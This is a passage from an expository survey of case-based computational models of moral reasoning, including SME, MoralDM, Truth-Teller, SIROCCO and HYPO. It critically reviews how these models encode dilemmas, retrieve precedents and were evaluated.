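PATIO   = {moves(agent, bomb), threatens(bomb, nine), dies(guest)}

GUEST   = {moves(agent, guest), threatens(bomb, nine), dies(guest)}

TROLLEY = {moves(agent, trolley), threatens(trolley, five), dies(worker)}
```

PATIO and TROLLEY match completely when the bomb is paired with the trolley and the guest with the worker. PATIO and GUEST match only partly. Matching their `moves` statements would pair the bomb in PATIO with the guest in GUEST, and then neither the threats nor the deaths could match. The best mapping matches the other two statements but not `moves`, for a Jaccard score of 2/4, or 0.50. TROLLEY is therefore the nearest precedent for PATIO, although no predicate refers to means or side effects. LOOP, the case with the looping track, has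 the same three statements as TROLLEY and gets the same verdict, which agrees with the students' average ratings.

This success depends on using one predicate, `moves`, for both throwing a bomb and diverting a trolley. SME usually matches relations only if their predicates are identical. If the encoder had written `throws` in the restaurant and `diverts` on the railway, PATIO would score 0.50 against both precedents, and the scores would give no basis for choosing between them.

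### Finding precedents and merging them

MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen") retrieves cases in two stages so that SME doesn't have to run on every stored case. The first stage summarises each case as a content vector, which records how often each predicate occurs. It compares two cases by multiplying their counts for each predicate and adding up the results. In the version that Blass and Forbus use, at most three cases go on to the second stage, where SME compares them with the target in full.

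The quick comparison ignores the predicates' arguments, which specify who does what to whom, so it can't distinguish self-defence from murder. It can also miss a good precedent whose predicates differ. Blass and Forbus accept this partly because people seem to have the same weakness. In experiments, people mostly recall stories that are similar on the surface, then draw conclusions from those that are also similar in structure. Experts are less easily misled by surface similarity. The bomb cases can mislead everyone else, because each is the case most likely to remind someone of the other.

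Another program, the Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine (SAGE), merges similar cases into a generalisation. When a new case arrives, SAGE uses MAC/FAC to find the most similar stored case or generalisation. If the similarity score is above a threshold, SAGE merges the two, puts abstract placeholders where the people or things differ, and gives each statement a probability equal to the share of the merged cases that contain it. Later comparisons use only the statements whose probability is above a cutoff.

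Suppose SAGE merges PATIO, TROLLEY and TRUCK, the case of the runaway truck. The statement that the agent moves the source of the threat has a probability of 1, while `bomb` and `railway` each have a probability of 1/3. A cutoff of 0.5 removes both details of the setting. The probabilities act as weights that nobody had to set by hand, but they reflect whatever the merged cases have in common, so if all three had taken place in restaurants, `restaurant` would also have a probability of 1.

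### MoralDM

Researchers at Northwestern University built a program around SME to simulate how people decide moral dilemmas. It tries to predict what most participants in an experiment chose, so a "correct" answer is one that matches the majority. *MoralDM*, by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, describes three parts that work on the predicates their language software produces: one compares the value of the options, one applies rules, and one looks for analogies.

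The rules depend on whether an option violates a sacred value, a value that people refuse to trade for anything else. MoralDM finds sacred values in a stored list of pairs, such as a person and dying, a forest and deforestation, or a factory worker and losing a job. If no sacred value is involved, MoralDM picks the option with the best outcome. If one is involved and the outcomes are not too different in size, it picks inaction.

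In one test scenario, a road safety programme saves 50 lives a year. The same money could save 200 lives in another area, but the 50 would then die. Most participants refused to move the money. MoralDM assigns a value of 150 to moving it and −150 to leaving it. Because deaths violate a sacred value, the model raises the parameter k in its order-of-magnitude comparison, treats the options as almost equal and selects inaction.

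These numbers don't fit the published formula, which counts two quantities as close when they differ by no more than k times the larger. The difference between 150 and −150 is 300, which is more than k · 150 for every k up to 1. The formula gives the reported result if it compares the lives themselves, 200 and 50, which count as close once k reaches 0.75. Dehghani adds that k starts at 1 − |a/b|, where a and b are the two quantities. This is 0.75 for 50 and 200, and it puts every pair exactly on the boundary between close and distant. On this reading, the sacred value and the causal structure of the case determine whether the quantities count as close, so it would make no difference whether the money could save 200 lives or 200,000.

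The analogy part of MoralDM uses SME to compare the new dilemma with every solved one. It accepts a candidate inference about what to do only if the similarity score exceeds a threshold and the options stand in the same order-of-magnitude relation in both cases. It then picks the choice with the most support, using average similarity to break ties. If the analogies and the rules lead to different choices, MoralDM follows the rules.

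Dehghani and colleagues tested it on two sets of scenarios, four from Waldmann and Dieterich's experiments and twelve from a 1999 study of sacred values by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. They used each scenario in turn as the target and the others in its set as precedents.

| Scenarios | Rules alone | Analogies alone | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from Waldmann and Dieterich | 4 | 3 | 4 |
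| 12 from Ritov and Baron | 8 | 11 | 11 |

In the larger set, analogies gave the right answer in three scenarios for which the rules gave none. One scenario the rules could not solve concerned Israeli settlements, and MoralDM had no entry stating that the land was sacred to anyone. Dehghani and colleagues take this as evidence that a program needs both methods, since nobody can write rules for every situation in advance.

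The score of 11 out of 12 is less impressive than it looks. Blass and Forbus later said that, apart from the eight cases they used themselves, "do nothing" was the right answer to every dilemma in the group's collection. If that includes Ritov and Baron's twelve, as it appears to, a program that always answered "do nothing" would have got all twelve right. Every precedent would also have had the same answer as the new case, so MoralDM could have chosen a poor match and still been right.

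For the four bomb-type scenarios, MoralDM has a rule that checks whether an act intervenes on the source of the harm or on a possible victim. That rule was based on Waldmann and Dieterich's findings, so reproducing them shows that the rule works as intended but isn't independent evidence that people reason this way. The task also differed slightly, because each student in the original study read about either throwing the bomb or throwing the guest, while MoralDM had to choose between the two.

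The similarity threshold has the same problem on a smaller scale. Dehghani chose 0.45 after trying several values on four scenarios from the test set. The dissertation's worked example is an analogy between the food convoy and a decision about moving a subsidy from a factory with 50 workers to one with 500. The two cases have a similarity score of 0.474, so a threshold of 0.50 would have excluded the analogy.

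Dehghani also tested how the analogy part improves with more precedents, using every possible selection from eight scenarios. The share of right answers rose steadily with the number of precedents, mostly because the program left fewer cases unanswered. The share of wrong answers was 18% with one precedent and 25% with seven, but the change was not statistically significant.

Which answer counts as "correct" also depends on whom one asks. Dehghani gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people in Iran. Most considered human life sacred, but 79% of those who did would still have sent the food convoy to the larger camp. Many explained that it is justified to sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one. After Dehghani added a rule for sacrifice, MoralDM matched the Iranian majority on all four dilemmas. This shows that the program is easy to adapt to a new population, but the match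 is to be expected because the rule was written after the results were known.

### Right or silent

Blass and Forbus extended MoralDM in 2015 and gave it a harder test. They used eight dilemmas in four pairs, including PATIO and GUEST. The cases in each pair closely resemble each other but have opposite verdicts, so each target had three possible precedents with the right verdict and four with the wrong one, including the other case in its pair.

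They compared four ways of finding a precedent. One ran SME on every stored case and served as the standard for the others. The other three used MAC/FAC to search the individual cases, the generalisations SAGE had made from them, or both. For each target, the program tried every possible selection from the other seven cases as its case base.

Searching the generalisations worked exactly as well as the exhaustive comparison. Searching individual cases gave almost 100% right answers when the case base held four cases, but only 75% when it held seven. Blass and Forbus explain that MAC/FAC returns at most three cases and that their program allowed only one further attempt. With more misleading cases stored, the program could run out of attempts before it reached a good one. It needed a second retrieval in 35% of trials when it searched individual cases, and in 25% when it searched generalisations.

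None of these methods could give a wrong answer, because the program checked each candidate inference against the known facts about the target and rejected the precedent if the two conflicted. It then tried another precedent or eventually gave no answer. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means the share of trials in which the program gave an answer.

The check was so effective because Blass and Forbus had added the right decision and a justification for it to each solved case. The justification for PATIO lists eight conditions, including that doing nothing violates a sacred value, that throwing the bomb prevents a bad outcome, and that the harm is not the means of preventing it. In the justification for GUEST, the harm is the means. If the program uses PATIO as a precedent for GUEST, SME infers that throwing the guest doesn't use a harm as a means. The program has already derived the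 opposite from its own rules, so the check rejects PATIO.

A much simpler program would apparently have done just as well. It would look only at the predicate for using a harm as a means, find a stored case with the same value, and copy the verdict. This would work whenever the case base held at least one of the three suitable precedents, and no method could work without one. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 3/7, or 43%, with one stored case and 71% with two. It reaches 100% with five or more, because only four cases are unsuitable. Generalisations and exhaustive matching can both reach this limit, but that does not show that structural similarity was needed.

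Blass and Forbus say that their program followed the doctrine of double effect without being given it. This is true in the limited sense that nobody wrote a rule against using a harm as a means, and the program had to get the verdict for each kind of case from the precedents. But the designers had already chosen the feature that separates the two kinds, written rules to detect it, and included it in every justification. They acknowledge that the domain was highly restricted, call the results preliminary, and hoped that a later version could learn such features from cases.

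The result about generalisations is still useful. When the program searched individual cases, near twins crowded out good precedents, as PATIO and GUEST do in a plain count, and merging cases prevented this. But the test used eight dilemmas about one principle, so it can't show whether merging would still help with hundreds of cases that illustrate many different principles.

### Stories people already know

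MoralDM relies on precedents that somebody gave it, while people may get many of theirs from the stories they grew up with. *Analogy and moral decision making* (Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues, 2009) tested whether such stories influence moral choices as structure mapping predicts. The figures here are from Dehghani's dissertation, which covers three Iranian stories, 364 participants in Iran and 48 students at Northwestern University.

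In one story, the famous wrestler Pourya Vali overhears his young opponent's mother praying that her son will win, so that he can buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali loses on purpose. In another, a boy soldier gives his life to stop an enemy tank. In a third, a farmer sees that rocks have covered a railway line, sets fire to his coat and stands in front of a train to stop it. For each story, participants read one modified version instead of the original and said what its hero should do.

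The versions changed different parts of the story. A surface change turned the wrestler into a table tennis player and the house into a wedding. A structural change kept the wrestling but had the mother hope for expensive new clothes. Some participants read a version with both kinds of change. Two of the stories also had a version that altered the sacred value, for instance by making the hero the less famous wrestler. If people apply a story they know by matching its structure, Iranians should choose sacrifice more often when only the surface has changed. Americans, who didn't know the stories, should answer all the versions similarly.

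The table gives the share who chose sacrifice, with Iranians first and Americans second.

| What changed | Wrestler | Boy soldier | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 83% / 7% | 50% / 33% | 83% / 46% |
| Structure | 65% / 0% | 32% / 17% | 56% / 37% |
| Both | 82% / 0% | 45% / 25% | 47% / 48% |
| Sacred value | 68% / 0% | 30% / 22% | not tested |

The farmer's story fits the prediction best. Iranians chose sacrifice much less often when its structure changed, whether or not the surface changed too, while Americans' answers varied little. The other two stories fit only partly. Changing both surface and structure should have made Iranians choose sacrifice less often than changing the surface alone, but it made almost no difference. Dehghani suggests that these versions reminded people of other Iranian stories that also praise sacrifice. The farmer's story has fewer alternatives that could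 come to mind, because every Iranian child reads the same version at school.

Some of the results have a simpler explanation, which is that the structural changes also gave the hero weaker reasons to make a sacrifice. A new house is a better reason to lose a match than new clothes, and in the altered farmer's story the stationmaster could reroute the train, so nobody needed to stand in front of it. Even someone who had never heard the original story might think sacrifice less appropriate in the altered version. The American group was meant to rule this out, but it had only about a dozen people for each version of the first two stories. Almost no Americans chose sacrifice in the wrestler's story, so the share could hardly fall. In the soldier's story it fell from 33% to 17%, and it also fell among Iranians. Dehghani reports a calculation that a larger American group would have been unlikely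 to show the whole Iranian pattern, but this doesn't show that the changes had no effect on Americans.

Participants also said which story came to mind and how it resembled the one they had read. Among Iranians who mentioned structural similarities to the wrestler's story, 92% chose sacrifice, while 71% of those who mentioned structural differences chose to win the match. We would expect this pattern if they were reasoning from the story. But they answered these questions after making their choice, so some may have been looking for similarities or differences that justified it.

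Dehghani then added the three stories to MoralDM and gave it the modified versions. It recommended sacrifice when only surface details had changed, and otherwise chose whatever benefited the hero. Without the stories, it always chose what benefited the hero, which Dehghani compares with the American results. The comparison holds for the wrestler's story but not for the farmer's, in which 37% to 48% of Americans chose sacrifice.

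In this simulation, the similarity score didn't distinguish between the versions, because every version was similar enough to its original to pass the threshold. A set of rules about whether the hero's intention had moral value distinguished them instead. One of these rules concerns whether the choice would hurt Muslims, which matters in the version of the soldier's story where a Serbian boy attacks Bosnian buses. The experiments with people provide some evidence that familiar stories affect moral choices, especially in the case of the farmer, but the simulation adds little to that evidence.

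### Does the encoding do the work?

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter raised a general objection to SME. As Turney summarises it, they argued that the person who writes the encodings does most of the hard work, rather than the program that compares them.

SME's original description of the solar system, for example, consists of twelve short expressions about the sun and a planet. In one, the sun's greater mass and its attraction together cause the planet to revolve around it. In another, the sun is hotter than the planet, but nothing connects this to any cause. SME gives more weight to connected expressions, so mass counts for more than temperature. Whoever wrote the description already knew that mass explains the orbit and temperature doesn't, and left out moons, comets and colours.

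Gentner, Forbus and their colleagues have replied mainly by building software that produces the encodings. Some programs work from sketches, some from models of physical systems and some from text. Turney finds that the programs still need a great deal of knowledge entered by hand. Users of the sketching program must label each part of a drawing with terms from a knowledge base of more than 58,000 hand-coded concepts, and the text program uses more than 28,000 phrase patterns.

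However, that knowledge is general, and most of it existed before anyone chose the test cases, so it is harder to tailor an encoding to a particular example. MoralDM took most of its vocabulary from ResearchCyc, a large collection of facts about everyday things.

In practice, the MoralDM group had a lot of freedom in what it encoded. Dehghani encoded eight of Ritov and Baron's twelve scenarios by hand because the language software couldn't translate them. For the other four, someone first rewrote the story in simplified English and then chose among the interpretations the software offered. The original convoy story mentions in brackets that no aeroplanes are available, and says that 100 people will die "as a result". The simplified version omits the aeroplanes and says that the order "will cause 100 people to die". Both changes are reasonable, but the second puts the causal relation into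 a form the software can find. The list of sacred values also follows the test scenarios closely. It includes an entry for an army operating in a nature reserve, which seems unlikely to have been added for general use.

The objection therefore applies to much of what MoralDM and its extension achieved, but it doesn't show that matching roles is useless. Someone has to encode that Hana killed Gus, but however careful the encoding, a program that ignores the predicates' arguments won't distinguish her from Carl. To find out how much SME adds, one could run SME and a plain count of shared predicates on the same encodings, preferably written by people who don't know the verdicts. Neither Dehghani and colleagues nor Blass and Forbus report such a comparison.

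Turney tried to do without hand-written relations altogether. His program takes two lists of words, such as "sun", "planet" and "gravity" for the solar system and "nucleus", "electron" and "electromagnetism" for the atom. It estimates how the words in each list are related from the phrases in which they occur together in a large collection of text. It then looks for the pairing between the lists that best preserves those relations. On twenty problems, half from science and half based on common metaphors, it paired 91.5% of the words as intended. People averaged 87.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

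This partly answers the objection, since nobody tells the program that planets revolve around the sun. But a person still supplies the lists, which must be the same length and contain only words with a partner in the other list. In the solar system example, somebody had already left out temperature. The method would also struggle with Gus and Hana, because a collection of text can show how words are generally related but doesn't record which of them made the threat.

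## How did Truth-Teller and SIROCCO compare real ethical cases?

In the 1990s Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, at the University of Pittsburgh, built two programs for comparing ethical cases. Truth-Teller takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a few paragraphs on their similarities and differences. SIROCCO takes a new problem in engineering ethics and looks for rules and past decisions that may bear on it. Both leave the verdict to the user, so nobody can test them by checking their verdicts.

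### How Truth-Teller represents a dilemma

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, took their idea of a good comparison from medical ethics, where ethicists were reviving casuistry. In 1988 the ethicist Carson Strong had proposed a procedure for difficult cases. One identifies the principles and duties that bear on the problem, lists the possible actions, and works out the morally relevant ways cases of that type can differ. For each action, one then finds a paradigm case in which it would be justified, and asks which paradigm is closest to the problem. Truth-Teller does only the comparison in the last step, and a person has to supply both cases.

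Every case in Truth-Teller has someone who must decide whether to tell the truth, someone who would hear it, and other people whom the decision affects. The encoder records how these people are related, choosing from a hierarchy of about 80 relationships. Some are familial or commercial, and others are more abstract, such as high trust or authority.

The encoder also lists the possible actions, which always include telling the truth and some way of not telling it, such as lying or keeping silent. Some cases have a further option. For example, Rick knows his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but he could talk to his father first.

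Finally, the encoder gives reasons for each action and says who would benefit. The reasons also form a hierarchy, which McLaren and Ashley based on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. Fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm are at the top, and every more specific reason falls under one of them. Truth-Teller also records whether a reason involves critical consequences, whether it is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it.

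These encodings include much more ethical judgment than those of PATIO and TROLLEY. The predicate `one_dies_if_act` records a fact, but not how much it matters or whether it counts for or against acting. In Truth-Teller, the person encoding a case has already decided which facts count as reasons and which action each one supports, so the program only has to compare the reasons in one case with those in another.

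### A lawyer and a coach

One published comparison is between the cases of Victor and Terry. Victor is a young lawyer with his own business whose client needs a complex transaction that he has never handled, and he must decide whether to tell the client that he is inexperienced. Terry coaches a children's baseball team. Halfway through the season he discovers that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and he must decide whether to ignore this. The encodings of the two cases contain the following reasons.

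| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| For telling the truth | The client's right to consumer information; the client's right to know about professional inexperience; avoiding an unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Fairness to the other teams under the rules of the game; an example of honesty for the children |
| For keeping silent | Financial gain; professional status | Competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

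None of Victor's six reasons is identical to any of Terry's four, so a Jaccard score over the reasons would be 0. Truth-Teller still finds similarities by moving up the hierarchy. In its first phase, alignment, it matches the client's two rights with the rules of the game, because all three belong under fairness. It also matches Victor's money and status with Terry's competitive advantage, because they all produce benefit. Terry's wish to set an example for the children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

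In the second phase, qualification, Truth-Teller assesses how strong the reasons are. It assigns a high level of trust and duty to the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience, because clients depend on their professional advisers. It assigns an average level to Terry's duty to the players on other teams. Both reasons are altruistic and backed by a principle. Both also get average criticality, because neither story mentions critical consequences. This closed-world assumption is doubtful in Victor's case, since a lawyer who mishandles a complex transaction could ruin a client.

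Truth-Teller then compares the aligned reasons without using numerical weights. One reason is stronger than another if it has higher criticality, or if it is ahead on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and behind on none. By this rule, fairness is a stronger reason for Victor than for Terry.

The rule often leaves two reasons unranked, for example when one involves more trust and the other is more altruistic. That seems better than making up a figure for how much altruism outweighs a given amount of trust. But the published definition is flawed, because if one reason has higher criticality, the other involves more trust, and they are otherwise equal, each counts as stronger than the other.

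### From reasons to a text

In the third phase, marshalling, Truth-Teller selects what to emphasise. It assigns each pair of cases to one of five types. Two types cover comparable dilemmas, which have either similar reasons on both sides or similarly critical consequences. A third covers cases that share reasons for only one of the actions. The last two cover dilemmas the program treats as incomparable, either because they have no similar reasons or because the consequences are critical in only one of them.

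Victor and Terry have similar reasons for telling the truth and for keeping silent, so Truth-Teller classifies their dilemmas as comparable. It selects the similarities to present first, and then the arguments that one or the other has the stronger case for honesty. Finally, it turns the selected material into prose, with roughly one sentence per point.

The resulting text gives one argument that Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth, which is that his client trusts him more. It gives four arguments that Terry does. Terry can set an example for children, and his reason for silence is weak because the competitive advantage is probably small. The other two are that his reasons for honesty are all principled and that they are all altruistic, while Victor's include future goodwill, which is neither.

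The four-to-one count is misleading. Two of the arguments for Terry rest on the same fact, that honesty might earn Victor some goodwill. It is also odd that this fact weakens Victor's case. He has several principled reasons to tell the client the truth, and the prospect of goodwill gives him another. It may make his honesty less admirable without making it a worse choice. The text seems to base the strength of the case for an action on how good the person's motives are.

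The text also omits two considerations in the encodings that favour Victor's side of the comparison. The first is a possible future harm to his client, which is a reason for honesty that Terry lacks. The second is Sammie's distress, which is a reason for silence that Victor lacks. Truth-Teller mentions Terry's unmatched reason for honesty but not Victor's, so its text is more one-sided than the encodings justify.

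A second comparison involving Victor shows how Truth-Teller's text changes with the type of comparison. In the other case, a man asks Josh where his neighbour Judy lives. Josh recognises him from the newspaper as a murderer who has killed two of his three ex-wives, and Judy is the third. Truth-Teller's text begins with the difference in consequences, because Judy's life is in danger, and describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare. It lists the less critical reasons in Victor's case, including the possible harm to his client, but leaves out who has the better case for honesty. This is sensible, since weighing Victor's professional status against Judy's life point by point would be absurd.

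### What the ethicists thought

McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade Truth-Teller's comparisons. The researchers chose twenty pairs of cases at random and mixed the program's comparisons with one written by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists knew that the set included both human and computer texts, but not which were which or how many there were of each. They graded each text from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context, as if it were an undergraduate's short answer, and ignored clumsy wording unless it affected the substance.

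In a second test, they graded five texts as a set. The texts compared Victor's case with five others, including Terry's and Josh's. The table gives the average grades.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

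One of the two human texts received the highest average grade on all three measures. Two of Truth-Teller's texts scored higher than the other human text on all three. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging and concluded that the program was somewhat successful, though not as good as people.

Two texts are far too few to establish a human standard, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledge. The average for the human texts also implies that the weaker one scored about 7.4 for reasonableness and 6.6 for completeness, so the two differ considerably. The people and the program also compared different pairs of cases, some of which may have been easier than others. A fairer test would have both write about the same pairs. McLaren and Ashley thought it was too early for that, since they mainly wanted to find out what to improve.

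They suggest that grades rose in the second test because seeing one case compared with several others made it easier to appreciate what the program was doing. This is plausible, especially as sensitivity to context went from having the lowest average grade to the highest. But the improvement is hard to interpret because the second test had graders assess sets of texts rather than single ones and included no texts written by people. Strong, whose procedure the program was meant to serve, was also one of the five graders.

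The ethicists' comments are more informative than the grades. Several criticised Truth-Teller for not considering hypothetical changes to the cases. It treats the encoded facts as fixed, so it can't test whether Victor's duty would change if an experienced colleague checked his work. The ethicists also tended to question matches between abstract reasons. One saw little point in grouping professional status with financial gain under "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley wondered whether a narrower heading, such as selfish job benefits, would have been more acceptable, or whether people mostly look for exact matches.

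Choosing a heading raises the same difficulty as describing the snail in *Donoghue v Stevenson*. If reasons have to match exactly, Victor and Terry have nothing in common, but if they only have to share one of the four headings at the top of the hierarchy, almost any two dilemmas will have something in common. A useful comparison needs a level in between, and Truth-Teller's designers chose the available levels when they built the hierarchy.

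### An archive of expert decisions

SIROCCO gets much of its ethical knowledge from decisions by the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The NSPE created the board in 1954 to advise on how its code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The board has seven licensed members, and its collection now contains more than 650 opinions.

A code of ethics consists of general rules, such as a duty to put public safety first. Nobody can apply such a rule by deduction alone, because it doesn't specify which dangers are serious enough or what an engineer should do if a client has asked for confidentiality. The board answers these questions case by case, and explains in its opinions which facts make a rule relevant and sometimes why one rule takes priority over another.

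McLaren and Ashley (2000) studied hundreds of ethics opinions and proposed that such explanations gradually define the principles extensionally. An extensional definition lists a concept's instances, as when someone explains "planet" by naming the planets, whereas an intensional definition states the conditions that something must satisfy. On this view, what "public safety" requires of engineers becomes clearer as experts connect the principle to a cracked beam in one case and an untested design in another. McLaren and Ashley call this operationalizing the principle, hence the name SIROCCO, which stands for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes.

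In Truth-Teller, the person encoding a dilemma writes the reasons directly into it. A user of SIROCCO instead describes what happened in a new case, and the program suggests principles that the board has tied to similar facts. If the board has already discussed a conflict between confidentiality and safety, for example, the user doesn't need to know about that conflict in advance.

A principle defined by past cases gives little guidance on situations unlike any the board has considered, and it preserves the board's mistakes along with its insights. NSPE also warns on its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* page that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have changed. An old opinion can therefore closely match the facts of a new problem and still lead the user to a rule that no longer applies.

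### How SIROCCO describes and retrieves cases

SIROCCO's Ethics Transcription Language restricts what an encoder can write. The encoder describes a case as a chronology of events, recording for each event a standard phrase for what happened, the people or things involved, and its place in time. The encoder also marks the conduct whose ethics are in question. A simple case might look like this, in illustrative wording.

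```
1. Owner    hires              Engineer
2. Engineer inspects           Building            after 1
3. Engineer discovers          Hazard              during 2
4. Owner    demands secrecy    about Hazard        after 3
5. Engineer withholds          Hazard from Tenants after 4   (questioned)
```

An unordered set of predicates would lose some of this. Suppose the owner had asked for confidentiality before the inspection, when neither he nor the engineer knew of any danger. The engineer would then have promised in good faith and learned only later that keeping the promise meant hiding a hazard. In the version above, the owner already knows about the hazard when he demands secrecy. Both versions contain the same kinds of events, and only the order shows whether the owner was trying to conceal the hazard when he asked for confidentiality.

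SIROCCO retrieves cases in two stages, much like MAC/FAC. It first makes a quick comparison to find stored cases with similar kinds of events. It then compares the most promising ones in more detail, using structural mapping to match the people, the events and their order.

SIROCCO then uses the links the board made between facts and principles. If a stored case also involves a hazard and a client who demanded secrecy, and the board applied the duty of public safety to those facts, SIROCCO can suggest that duty for the new case. It can also suggest other cases the board cited. A stored case can therefore be useful even if only part of it resembles the new problem, whereas in a nearest-neighbour program one important difference can make a precedent misleading.

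### Predicting what the board would cite

McLaren and Ashley tested whether links between facts and principles help a program predict which principles and past cases are relevant. They report that SIROCCO predicted these more accurately than competing methods without such links. In a later account (2003), McLaren describes two of these comparisons, one with a version of SIROCCO from which he had removed the links and one with a program that searched the full text of the cases.

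The comparison with the reduced version is more useful for explaining the result. A difference between SIROCCO and a text search could come from the special language, the structural mapping or the links. If the reduced version lacks only the links, they are the most likely explanation for any difference between it and SIROCCO. The published tests of MoralDM include no such comparison.

The result shows only that SIROCCO did better than its rivals, and it could still have made many errors. Some of those errors may come from using the board's citations as the standard of relevance. The board doesn't have to mention every principle that applies, and a different panel might have cited other cases. A sensible rule that SIROCCO suggests counts as a mistake if the board didn't mention it. And if the board habitually cites certain rules whether or not they add much, a program can score well by copying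 that habit.

SIROCCO also sometimes gave advice when it would have been better to report that it had too little knowledge to do so. McLaren and Ashley (2001) therefore added three rules for withholding suggestions, each based on deeper knowledge of how the matching algorithm works, and found that these rules could improve its advice overall. This approach is more sophisticated than a single similarity threshold but has a similar drawback, because a program that withholds more suggestions may also withhold some good ones. For an engineer, the drawback is probably worth accepting, since an irrelevant precedent from an ethics board could seem more authoritative than it should.

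### The cost of encoding

Both programs depend on people to translate stories into a format the program can use. Truth-Teller's stories are only a few sentences long, but the encoder must still specify the relationships, the actions, the reasons for each action, and whom those reasons benefit. For SIROCCO, someone has to read a full opinion, reconstruct the order of events, and record which facts the board used to justify which principle. A project with hundreds of opinions can spread this work over years, but every user with a new problem also has to learn enough of the format to describe it.

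McLaren and Ashley built a web-based tool for entering cases, partly to make the encodings more consistent. A fixed vocabulary helps, because two encoders who choose from the same list can't invent different names for the same event. They still have to decide which events to include and how finely to divide them. In the example, one person might add that the engineer warned the owner's lawyer, while another might think this too minor to mention. To test how reproducible the encodings are, several people would have to encode the same cases independently, without seeing the board's conclusions, so that someone could measure how often they agreed and whether their disagreements changed what SIROCCO retrieved. McLaren and Ashley tested how sensitive the first stage of retrieval was to small variations, which addresses part of the problem, but a program that tolerates small variations can still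 depend heavily on one large encoding choice.

Keeping the board's conclusions from the encoders would reduce the risk of tailoring that worried Dehghani and colleagues. But even encoders who read only the board's summary of the facts would be using a version that presumably leaves out whatever the board thought irrelevant. A practising engineer with a new problem has no such summary and has to work out which facts matter. Tests on published cases may therefore overstate how well SIROCCO would work for that engineer.

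### Why neither program gives a verdict

In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren (2006) discussed both programs as examples of how computers might support human ethical reasoning. He believed that people are obliged to reach their own ethical conclusions, and that a program that proposed decisions would oversimplify that obligation. He thought a program should instead provide information that helps people think, such as a precedent they had forgotten or a difference they had overlooked. His programs differ in this respect from GenEth, a later system that learns principles for choosing between actions.

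McLaren's 2011 chapter of the same title describes several obstacles to automating ethics. Principles are too abstract for formal deduction. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is best, and programming any of the main theories requires simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. People's ethical beliefs are also varied, poorly understood and often bound up with religion.

These obstacles are reasons for caution, but they don't show that a program should never give a verdict. Human advisers also lack an agreed theory, and they still say what they think a client should do. Better methods might also reduce some of the technical obstacles. The argument from obligation is different because it would apply even to a program that was always right. It is most convincing for professionals such as Victor, who have accepted responsibility for their decisions and have time to consider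 advice. It is weaker where nobody is available to decide, or where the person deciding is likely to do worse than the program.

A program can also influence a decision without recommending one. Truth-Teller's comparison of Victor and Terry lists four arguments on one side and one on the other, which a reader could reasonably take as a judgement about which case for honesty is stronger. The imbalance comes partly from counting goodwill twice and leaving out the possible harm to Victor's client. A reader could discover this only by looking at the encoding.

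## Can cases be compared without a similarity score?

Truth-Teller ranks reasons without numerical weights. Before working on it, Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that ranks whole cases without them. HYPO generates arguments about trade secrets, usually over whether a defendant has misused a plaintiff's confidential information. HYPO and its successor, CATO, describe each case as a set of factors, which are predicates labelled with the side they favour. CATO has thirteen factors for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives some examples. Security measures by the plaintiff and deception by the defendant both favour the plaintiff. It helps the defendant if the plaintiff told outsiders the secret, or if anyone could discover it by taking the product apart.

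This format makes descriptions of lawsuits very short. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021), for example, describes the Yokana case as three factors and a decision against the plaintiff.

Moral cases can have factors too. Suppose Nadia promises to keep a friend's secret, and he then tells her he is going to attack his former landlord. People who have considered the case agree that she should warn somebody. In the encodings below, a plus marks a factor that favours disclosure and a minus marks one that favours secrecy. THREAT is Nadia's case, and the other two have not been decided.

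```
THREAT      = {+serious_threat, +identifiable_victim,
               -promise_of_secrecy}                     verdict: disclose

LAST_RESORT = {+serious_threat, +identifiable_victim,
               -promise_of_secrecy, +no_other_means}

TRUST       = {+serious_threat, +identifiable_victim,
               -promise_of_secrecy, -trust_at_stake}
```

In LAST_RESORT, only disclosure would protect the victim. In TRUST, the person who made the promise runs a support group whose members would stop confiding in her if she broke it.

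Both new cases share three predicates with THREAT and add one, so both have a Jaccard score of 3/4. The score doesn't reflect that the added predicate strengthens the argument for disclosure in LAST_RESORT and weakens it in TRUST. Tversky's ratio model also gives the two cases equal scores, 3/(3 + α), unless the added predicates have different weights.

### How HYPO ranks precedents

HYPO looks for precedents that are on point, meaning they share factors with the new case. One precedent is more on point than another if it shares all the factors that the other shares with the new case, and at least one more. Suppose the new case is TRUST, and the case base contains THREAT and two other precedents. THREAT shares three factors with TRUST, including the serious threat and the promise. One of the other precedents shares only those two, so THREAT is more on point. The other shares only the damage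 to trust, which isn't one of THREAT's three. HYPO can't rank this precedent against THREAT, even though THREAT shares more factors with TRUST, because neither set of shared factors contains the other.

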